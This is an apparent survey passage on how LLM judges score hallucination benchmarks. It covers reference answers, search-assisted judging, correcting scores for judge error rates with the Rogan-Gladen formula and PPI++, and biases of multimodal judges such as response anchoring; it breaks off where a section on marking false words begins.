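A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked finance professionals to write 160 questions with full answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with the finance professionals marking the answers to their own questions. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they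 had written themselves, or with one written by a person.

The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human markers, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o marked one answer at a time in the first two rows and chose the correct answer from a pair in the last two.

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
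| Single answers, questions GPT-4o got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answers, questions GPT-4o got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Pairs, questions GPT-4o got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs, questions GPT-4o got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's verdicts without a human reference were little better than chance on questions it couldn't answer itself. Using its own answer as the reference didn't help, since that answer was usually wrong. Giving it a human reference fixed most of the problem. A small model with a human reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

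This is a serious problem for tests of hallucination, because their designers often select questions that models get wrong, as in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric. A judge without a reference would then be weakest on the questions in the test. Current models could answer more of the finance questions than GPT-4o did, but they would have the same problem judging answers to questions written to be hard for them.

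People don't have to write the references themselves. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement was 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, with overlapping margins of error. Agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with one that people had edited to be wrong.

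A plausible but wrong reference answer is worse for a judge than no reference, and such references occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Having people check model-written references would catch such errors and probably takes less work than having them write every answer.

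### When the judge knows too much

An informed judge can still miss an unsupported claim if it learned in training that the claim is true. Qi and colleagues tested this with 1,336 summaries like the ones about Belfast. Of these, 501 had a true addition, 410 had a false addition and 425 had neither. The judge was given the article and the summary, and was asked whether the article supported the summary and whether the summary was true. The table shows how often GPT-4o classified each kind of summary correctly.

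| | Plain prompt | Told to think step by step | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition | 40.5% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| False addition | 94.9% | 94.4% | 82.9% |
| No addition | 50.6% | 73.4% | 47.8% |

GPT-4o detected almost all the false additions but fewer than half of the true ones. Step-by-step reasoning made this worse. In one case, the summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the article didn't mention. GPT-4o labelled the phrase true but irrelevant in its reasoning, then classified the summary as faithful to the article.

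Qi and colleagues read 30 of the true additions that GPT-4o had misclassified after reasoning step by step. GPT-4o had labelled 19 of them free of hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the article supported the addition. It had called nine false for lack of evidence, and the other two errors came from faulty reasoning. The 19 matter most for a test of grounding alone, since a summary that the judge calls false still counts as unsupported.

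In the last column, the judge received a passage from the article and a background fact for each claim. The extra material helped with true additions but hurt with false ones. The background facts came from a knowledge base that GPT-4o had written, so they were not independent evidence when GPT-4o was the judge. In a sample of 50 entries from the knowledge base, 94% were accurate.

The results suggest that asking one judge about grounding and truth together is risky. A tester who cares only about grounding could ask the judge to cite the sentence that supports each claim, as in the experiment with numbered sentences. Even if the judge's training data included Belfast's location, the judge would still have to find a sentence in the article that gives it.

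### Can the judge find the evidence itself?

A judge that isn't given the source can search for evidence, as SAFE does. Searching can show whether a claim is true, but not whether a particular document supports it. A web search for the house question would find building costs but wouldn't show whether the three passages mentioned them. The same limit applies to a private report or a user's photograph.

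Searching helps some judges of factuality much more than others. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, wrote factual errors into one of two long answers and asked judges which answer was better. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o was right 63% of the time with a short prompt and 81% when it could use a fact-checking tool with web search. With a more detailed prompt, which also asked it to write its own answer first, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time without the tool and only 80% with it.

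Most of the improvement could therefore have come from a better prompt. Non-experts chose correctly about 77% of the time, excluding pairs they called ties, so even the judge without search did about as well. A paper that reports a large gain from search should use a well-prompted judge as its baseline.

Search can also make up for gaps in a list of reference answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in a short-answer dataset were correct. The references were often incomplete or out of date, and a judge that saw only the references repeated many of these mistakes.

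Their alternative, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it contains a serious factual error. Otherwise, it checks the answer against a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A language model writes the search queries from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards pages that seem to support it. If the note isn't enough to decide, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

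| | Judge with references only | FactForm |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on correct answers | 19.8% | 8.2% |
| Average error on incorrect answers | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Balanced error (the average of the two) | 11.2% | 7.7% |

FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the judge given only references, but accepted more incorrect ones. At these error rates, the judge given only references would make fewer mistakes overall if more than about 72% of the answers were wrong, which can happen on a very hard benchmark. That judge would also improve if the references were more complete, as they probably are in SimpleQA Verified.

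Searching for every answer takes time and money. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore lets the judge search only when it is unsure. The judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge, along with a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the judge searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict and leaves the answer for a person.

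Badshah and colleagues use labelled answers to set the thresholds so that, with high confidence, the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives stays below a chosen limit. To guarantee at most 5% wrong verdicts with 95% confidence, a judge with one fixed pair of thresholds would have to give at least 59 verdicts on labelled answers without a mistake. With a looser limit of 20%, the model Qwen3-14B could judge about 45% of the answers to one set of trivia questions without searching. Adding search let the judges give verdicts on substantially more answers at the same limit.

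The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels it is based on. Badshah and colleagues labelled answers by comparing them with references, using exact matching, word overlap or another language model. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues found that exact matching rejected 42% of correct answers. A judge could therefore stay below the limit partly by repeating the mistakes in the reference list.

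### When a model acts on a blind judge's complaints

Developers also use judges to improve answers, by passing the judge's complaints back to the model and asking it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements such as a minimum length or a particular keyword. IFEval measures instruction-following, not hallucination, but a program can check the revised answers without a judge. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses and then revised them.

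| Feedback to the model | Requirements met after one revision |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a blind judge | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from an informed judge | 88% |
| A perfect list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The blind judge's complaints made the responses worse. The models had met 84% of the requirements before revising. After the complaints, they fixed 90 failed requirements but broke 331 that they had met. After a bare request to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In a longer test on 300 of the responses, three rounds of complaints from a blind judge lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%.

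This judge had unusually little information, because it saw the response without any of the instruction. A more realistic judge might see the user's request but not the rules a developer has set separately. Kumar and colleagues imitated that situation by hiding only the specific requirements, and the share of requirements met still fell by eight points.

Complaints from a judge without the source were not always more harmful than a bare request to revise. On factual questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% after the complaints and to 74% after a bare request, so the complaints may have added little harm of their own. On arithmetic problems, the bare request did much more harm, lowering accuracy from 88% to 69%, while the complaints lowered it to 85%.

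Giving a judge the source didn't guarantee useful complaints. As an informed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the results on all three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference on factual questions and slightly lowered accuracy on arithmetic, where most of its complaints were wrong. Developers using a judge this way should therefore compare the revised answers with both the originals and the answers a model gives when asked to revise without being shown any complaints.

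## How often judges agree with people and what their errors do to a score

A judge makes mistakes even when it has all the material it needs, and those mistakes become part of the published score. Testers use judges anyway because the cheaper alternative, comparing the words of an answer with a reference, is often much worse. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on short factual questions.

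Their word-matching score was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest run of words that the answer and the reference have in the same order, allowing gaps:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × words in the shared run / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

By a common convention, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. Suppose the question is who first walked on the Moon and the reference is "Neil Armstrong". The correct reply "The first person who walked on the Moon, in July 1969, was Neil Armstrong" has 14 words and shares two with the reference. It scores 4/16, or 0.25, so it counts as a hallucination. The wrong reply "Louis Armstrong" scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes.

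Three people labelled each of 200 answers from a small Mistral model. The published precision, recall and agreement fit the following counts.

| | Word matching | Judge (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 70) | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers flagged (of 130) | 100 | 24 |
| Agreement with people (Cohen's κ) | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Word matching and the judge found the same number of wrong answers, but word matching also rejected 77% of the correct ones, compared with 18% for the judge. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary answers.

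Bad labels can also make a weak detector look good. One simple detector flags an answer as suspect if the model gave its wording a low probability. Janiak and colleagues measured such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. On the Mistral model's answers to one set of questions, this detector scored 0.852 when word matching labelled the answers and 0.584 when the judge did. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives about 31%. The detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

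Answer length explains part of this. Word matching tends to reject long answers, so a detector that only responds to length appears to find errors. But some detectors scored higher with the judge's labels, which also contain errors because the judge rejected some correct answers.

### Good rankings and bad verdicts

Another way to test a judge is to make an answer steadily worse and see whether its score falls. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gatti Pinheiro wrote five versions of the answer to each of 100 questions, ranging from a faithful paraphrase to one with 80% of its facts changed. The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs the scorer orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so a perfect ranking has a τ of 1.

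| Method | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Six models asked directly to rate the answer | 0.70–0.86 |
| Three systems that split the answer into claims and check each one | 0.94–0.96 |

The near-perfect rankings came from splitting answers into claims rather than asking a judge to rate them. Llama 3.3 reached 0.86 when it rated answers directly and 0.94 when it split them into claims for a separate model to check. The test suits claim-splitting because each version of an answer has more false claims than the last. All six direct judges were also fairly small open models, so their results are weak evidence about stronger judges.

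Even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee correct verdicts. Imagine that a judge gives these scores to different versions of two answers:

| | No errors | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a film | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Answer about a tax rule | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The judge ranks the versions of each answer in the right order, but no single cutoff gets all six verdicts right. Any cutoff low enough to pass the correct tax answer also passes the film answer that contains an error.

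Many hallucination tests need a verdict on each answer. FACTS Grounding, for example, fails an answer for a single unsupported claim. Telling a perfect answer from one with a small mistake is much harder than noticing that most of the facts have changed.

### The judges behind FACTS Grounding

Cheng and colleagues chose the judges for the second version of FACTS Grounding by testing them on 320 answers that people had labelled. They published only percentages, but these imply that 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 were not. The table gives the resulting counts and balanced accuracy for some of the judges.

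| Judge and prompt | Grounded answers passed (of 252) | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt (chosen) | 210 | 33 | 75.9% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5, new prompt (chosen) | 183 | 46 | 71.6% | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 234 | 19 | 79.1% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 249 | 10 | 80.9% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
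| Calling every answer grounded | 252 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1% | 50.0% |

Both chosen judges were less accurate than a rule that labels every answer grounded. The rule makes 68 errors, compared with 77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91 for GPT-5, but it cannot measure hallucination because it never detects any. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the judges tested, but its results were close to the rule's, and it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers.

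The chosen judges do better on macro-F1 because it gives ungrounded answers as much weight as grounded ones. The rule that passes every answer has an F1 of 88.1% on grounded answers and zero on ungrounded ones, for an average of 44.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash has F1 scores of 84.5% and 46.2%, for an average of 65.3%.

The two chosen judges have almost the same macro-F1, but GPT-5 is about four points ahead on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between three judges to test which measure best identifies the judge that ranks models correctly. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7% and plain accuracy 67.5%. But there were only 68 ungrounded answers, so the difference between the two chosen judges is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49% of those answers, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

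The judge's prompt affected the results as much as the choice of model. Under the new wording, GPT-5 caught 46 ungrounded answers instead of 19, but it also rejected 69 grounded answers instead of 18. The same change made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, and it caught seven ungrounded answers instead of 23. A prompt that improves one judge can make another worse, so testers need to validate each prompt with the model that will use it.

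These error rates also limit the scores a model can get. The leaderboard averages the verdicts of the two chosen judges. At the rates in the table, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42%. Scores would therefore span only about 36 points instead of 100, and a true difference of ten points between two models would appear as less than four.

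o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%) have published scores below 42%. One possible reason is that answers also fail if they don't address the user's request. Another is that the judges may be stricter on these models than they were on the 320 labelled answers.

### The judge behind FACTS Multimodal

Cheng and colleagues also compared the FACTS Multimodal judge's two verdicts, on coverage and on contradictions, with people's labels.

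| | Coverage | No-Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 64.2% | 82.3% |
| Bad answers caught | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Macro-F1 | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 73.4% | 80.3% |

For Coverage, the judge failed more than a third of the answers that people considered complete. It was somewhat better at judging contradictions, but it missed more than a fifth of them.

If the judge's two kinds of mistake are independent, a complete answer without contradictions has a 53% chance of passing both checks (0.642 × 0.823), so a flawless model would score about 53%. The highest score in December 2025 was 46.9%, about 6 points lower. Cheng and colleagues say that the suite leaves considerable room for improvement, but on this part of it, much of the gap between the top score and 100% may come from the judge's mistakes.

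These rates probably apply to whole answers, but this isn't certain. Annotators looked for contradictions sentence by sentence, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they combined those labels or how many answers they used. The precision and recall imply that about 28% of the labelled items had a contradiction, which would be a lot if the items were single sentences.

### High agreement can hide a bias

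A judge's mistakes do less harm to an average score if they cancel out. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where they didn't. The benchmark's questions are about South Korean fire-safety rules, and a GPT-4o judge compares each answer with the fire agency's official reply. Two of the researchers also marked a set of GPT-4o's answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
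|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but its mistakes were 12 times as likely to be too harsh as too lenient. It put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%. Many of the harsh verdicts came when the official answer was short and the judge counted the model's extra detail as a fault.

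Judges can also be far too lenient. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) studied AI systems that store short notes about past conversations. In one example, a user says "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system stores the promotion as an established fact. The note may be true, but the conversation supports only a rumour, so the note fails a grounding check.

Kwon marked 20 of 44 such notes as likely to mislead a later reader, then gave the conversations and notes to two judges with the same instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed ten. Haiku raised no false alarms, so its verdicts would have put the share of misleading notes at 14%, compared with Kwon's 45%. Haiku's explanation was often that the note preserved the core fact, so it was checking that the note kept the claim without checking that it also kept the doubt about it.

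The same judge, Haiku, did far better on 46 examples that Kwon had written with unusual expressions of doubt, catching 24 of the 26 bad ones (92%). It found only 30% of the errors in notes that a real system had produced, so validation on the written examples alone would have overstated the share of errors it finds. Test designers often write their own examples because real errors are hard to collect, but a judge's results on them may be a poor guide to how it performs on real output.

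Kwon's labels are uncertain too, because they come from one person. In a separate set of notes based on emails, Kwon relabelled 40 items and gave only 28 the same label. That kind of inconsistency can't easily explain the difference between 30% and 92%, but the figures are rough.

### What a person sees when checking a judge

Lai and Huang tested whether false text beside an image misleads models, and they checked their GPT-4o mini judge in several ways. In the largest manual check, one of the researchers reviewed 719 of the judge's decisions and accepted 718 (99.9%).

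The reviewer could see the judge's decision while deciding whether to accept it. People may go along with a proposed label in doubtful cases, and accepting a label as reasonable is easier than choosing the same label independently. The 99.9% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A smaller check compared the judge with manual labels on 200 GPT-5.1 answers and found 99.5% agreement.

As another check, Lai and Huang gave a judge only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, without indicating which kind of text had accompanied the image.

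| Text beside the image | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|
| False | 85.7% |
| True | 92.5% |
| Irrelevant | 92.5% |
| All 1,799 replies | 90.2% |

The judges disagreed about roughly one reply in ten, but their average scores differed by only 0.8 points because their disagreements mostly cancelled out, unlike the legal judge's mistakes. This is good evidence that knowing the test condition did not change the average score much. But agreement was lowest for false text, the condition behind the paper's main results, and the shift there could be larger than the average over all conditions suggests.

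Gemini 3 Flash wrote the expected answers, and the reviewer and the second judge both assumed they were correct. A better check would have people label the replies while looking at the image, without seeing the judge's verdict or the expected answer.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the score. Suppose that a share *t* of a model's answers are truly free of contradictions. The judge passes a share *s* of those answers (its sensitivity) and a share *f* of the answers that do have contradictions. Here *f* is the false-positive rate, because passing an answer is the positive verdict. The share of all answers that the judge passes is then

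*r* = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives

*r* − *f* = *t* × (*s* − *f*)

and so

*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

The validation of FACTS Multimodal gives *s* = 0.823 and *f* = 1 − 0.783 = 0.217 for the No-Contradiction verdict. GPT-5's corrected share is (0.647 − 0.217) / (0.823 − 0.217), or 71%.

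| | Passed by the judge | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Grok 4 | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.0% | 0.5% |

The correction raises high scores and lowers low ones, because a model with many good answers loses more from harsh verdicts than it gains from lenient ones, while a model with many bad answers gains more than it loses. With these rates, the two effects cancel out at a score of 55%.

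The correction also widens the gaps between models. GPT-5 leads Grok 4 by 32.7 points before it and by 54 after. Collot and colleagues show that a judge's errors multiply every true difference by *s* − *f*, which is 0.606 here. The models stay in the same order as long as *s* and *f* are the same for all of them.

### Signs that the assumptions are wrong

The correction assumes that the error rates were measured on whole answers, that the human labels are right, and that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every model. The result for Grok 4 Fast is a reason to doubt that all three hold, because it implies that only about one answer in 200 was free of contradictions, which seems implausibly low.

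The problem is clearer in the Coverage scores. For that verdict, *s* is 0.642 and *f* is 0.174, so no model should pass more than 64.2% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 68.4% of the time, which the formula corrects to 109%, so the published rates can't be right for every model on the leaderboard. The validation sample may have been small, the leaderboard may use a different cutoff for completeness, or the judge may recognise complete answers from Gemini 3 Pro more often than those from other models.

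Correcting a judge's score with error rates measured on different examples can still leave a large error. Haiku flagged 14% of Kwon's real notes. Correcting that figure with Haiku's error rates on the specially written examples would raise it only to 15%, still far from 45%.

### How unequal mistakes reverse a ranking

Suppose 70% of model A's answers are good, compared with 65% of model B's. The judge passes 20% of bad answers from either model, but passes 80% of A's good answers and 90% of B's, perhaps because B writes in a plainer style.

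| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Share passed by the judge | 62.0% | 65.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70.0% | 75.8% |

The judge scores the worse model 3.5 points higher, and correcting both models' scores with A's error rates increases that lead to 5.8 points. This happens because the formula enlarges the difference between the scores whether or not it is real.

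Differences of this size could matter on a real leaderboard. GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.9 points on contradictions in FACTS Multimodal. If the judge passed 82% of GPT-5's good answers but only 74% of Gemini's, that would account for the whole lead. The published validation doesn't give separate error rates for each model, so it can't rule this out.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher on the biology questions. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

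| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts wrongly scored Gemma well below Qwen. The shared correction made this error much larger and gave an interval that excluded the true value. The difference *s* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for the two models avoided a confidently wrong result, but dividing by 0.09 made the estimate too uncertain to be useful.

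PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model, was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead. It overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. Fiedler concludes that testers should distrust every estimate when a judge is this weak, which seems right. Gemma 4 31B, used as a second judge, also reversed the raw ranking.

Biology was an extreme case, but the mathematics questions also produced a false winner. The two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the judge's error rates for them were not clearly different. Yet the raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 4.6 points and the shared correction put it behind by 8.9, and both intervals excluded zero. A small difference between two models is therefore doubtful even when a check finds no clear difference in the judge's error rates for them.

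### How many answers people need to label

The correction makes a score less precise, for two reasons. Dividing by *s* − *f* magnifies the random error in the judge's pass rate, and the estimates of *s* and *f* have random errors of their own. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula:

variance of *t* = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

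Here *n* is the number of test answers, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of answers that people labelled good and bad. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

GPT-5's raw score of 64.7% on the 1,522 questions of FACTS Multimodal has a margin of error of 2.4 points. The score corrected for the judge's errors, 71%, would have a margin of 4.0 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Estimating those rates from labelled answers widens the margin further. The next table assumes that 72% of the labelled answers are good, as the validation figures imply.

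| Answers labelled by people | Correction formula | Human labels alone | Human labels and judge (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.8 points | ±6.3 points | ±5.3 points |
| 500 | ±6.9 points | ±4.0 points | ±3.5 points |

In the last two columns, the labelled answers are a random sample of GPT-5's own. Using those labels alone would give a more precise result than combining them with the judge's verdicts in the correction formula. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a judge equally good at recognising good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. The No-Contradiction judge is right only 80% of the time.

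Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of answers, and none met the standard either. GPT-4.1 mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

PPI++ makes better use of a weak judge. It takes the score from the human-labelled answers and adjusts it according to whether the judge gives higher marks to the full set than to the labelled sample:

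estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human labels. If the judge is no better than chance, λ falls to about zero and the method uses only the human labels.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction for a different reason. It still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. In one simulation, they kept the share at 50% in the test and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. The older correction remained unbiased, but a simpler relative of PPI++ became biased. A tester could therefore label one set of answers and reuse it for every new model.

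Whether labels from one model can be reused for another depends on whether the judge's error rates are similar for both, and Fiedler's results show that reuse can fail badly. When the comparison between models matters, the evidence favours labelling a random sample from each. Reuse is more reasonable after someone has checked several models and found similar error rates, but a new model with a different style of answer would still need its own check.

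Other recent work also accounts for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and uses them in a statistical test that limits the chance of a false positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the error rates to differ between groups of answers, which could help if a judge is less accurate on, say, long answers than on short ones.

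Fiedler also recommends that anyone publishing a judge-based score state whether it is raw or corrected, how many answers people labelled, and whether the same labels serve several models. They should also give the judge's two error rates with margins of error and, when comparing models, the rates for each one. Cheng and colleagues publish more about their judges than many test designers do, but their figures pool all the models. Labelling 200 answers from each of the 15 models on their leaderboard would take 3,000 labels, roughly two for every question in FACTS Multimodal. An alternative that needs fewer labels is to label answers only from models whose scores are close, because a judge's mistakes are most likely to reverse those rankings.

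## How judges fail when they must look at the image

A rubric or reference answer never covers everything in a picture, so many testers also show the judge the picture. A *multimodal judge* receives the image, the question and one or more answers. Depending on the test, it returns a score for each answer, a preference between two, a ranking of several, or a list of the false words in one answer.

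*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. One answer says that the photograph doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely says it is inscribed on the bench. The judge chose the answer with the name. But when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the name couldn't be determined from the image. So the judge accepted the false description even though it could read the image correctly.

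### Separating misreading from anchoring

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges misread an image and how often they rely on the answer's description instead of what they can see, which is called *response anchoring*. They took correct answers about images and changed visible details, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. A judge made an error if it failed to rate the correct version above the false one. For each error, the researchers checked the judge's reply to a direct question about the image. They attributed the error to misreading if the reply was wrong and to response anchoring if it was right.

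| Judge | Correct | Misreading | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after further training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Anchoring caused more than half of the errors in every row, so better vision alone would leave many of them uncorrected. The split is approximate because a judge that guesses the right answer to the direct question will seem to have seen the detail. The three judges are small open models, and the split may differ in larger ones.

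The untrained judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the false answer contained bad reasoning as well as wrong visible details, but their accuracy dropped by over 10% when only the visible details were wrong. A judge validated on answers that are bad in several ways will therefore look more reliable than it is at catching hallucinations.

To train the judge further, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, a version with false visible details, and a version with both false details and faulty reasoning. They rewarded the judge for ranking the three in that order and gave partial reward for a nearly correct ranking. Anchoring errors fell by almost half and misreading errors by just under a third.

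The gains were much smaller on ordinary answers. On pairs where people preferred one answer, Flex-Judge's agreement with them rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%, while GPT-4o reached 73.6%. The larger improvement in the table came from a test that used the same kind of edits as the training data. The special examples may not have been essential, since training on ordinary preference pairs produced about 70% of the gain in correlation with people's scores in a separate comparison.

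Park and colleagues also report that their trained judge scores single answers about as well as GPT-4o. They give an average correlation with people's scores of 0.47 for their judge and 0.44 for GPT-4o. But the two averages don't seem to have been calculated the same way. A plain average of the published results for the 14 task collections is also 0.44 for GPT-4o, but 0.35 for the trained judge.

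### Preferring the fuller answer

Zou and colleagues suspected that judges accept false descriptions because they favour the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, context or detail. To test this, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Its picks agreed with people's on 91 of 100 pairs from the main benchmark. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer.

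| Judge | Agreement with people, with image | Agreement, no image | With image, people preferred the fuller answer | With image, people preferred the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 33.3% |

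Removing the image made little difference to how often the judges agreed with people overall. People preferred the fuller answer in about 68% of pairs, so a program that always chose it would have agreed with them more often than any of the eight judges tested. If people had preferred the fuller answer only half the time, GPT-4o would have agreed with them about 56% of the time, not far above guessing.

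The judges may have used the image even though its overall effect was small, because it could have changed many verdicts, improving some and worsening others. It also helped more on pairs where people rejected the fuller answer. The last two columns are stronger evidence of a bias, but people can prefer a shorter answer for reasons other than accuracy, so a judge that disagrees with them there has not necessarily accepted a false statement.

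Zou and colleagues also corrected human labels that they considered wrong. For a photograph of a long row of flags, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 to one that said there were too many to count. The researchers reversed this label because there were clearly more than 27. The reversal seems right, but such corrections add pairs in which the more specific answer loses, which could increase the measured bias.

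Length explains only part of the effect. When GPT-4o padded the shorter answers to about the length of the longer ones without adding information, the gap between GPT-4o's last two columns narrowed from 59.0 to 44.6 points. An abstention is usually less informative than an invented answer, so in a hallucination test, a judge with this bias could rank a model that makes up the park's name above one that abstains.

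The proposed remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge write a corrected text before it compares the answers:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image and fixes or removes unsupported claims. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text.
3. It compares the original answers with that text.

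| GPT-4o as judge | Overall agreement | People preferred the fuller answer | People preferred the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Comparison with its own answer to the question | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Using the judge's own answer as the reference made overall agreement slightly worse, because the judge rejected true details that its own answer had left out. BIRCH avoids this by starting from the details in the answers being compared. It helped all eight judges, but roughly doubled the time per comparison in a test on one of them. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right less than half the time when people rejected the fuller answer. The corrected text can also be wrong, as when the judge left an answer's "5.2 million" uncorrected although the true figure was 5,200 million.

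### Marking the exact false words

A preference or score doesn't reveal which statement is false. Three benchmarks therefore ask the judge to mark the false words:

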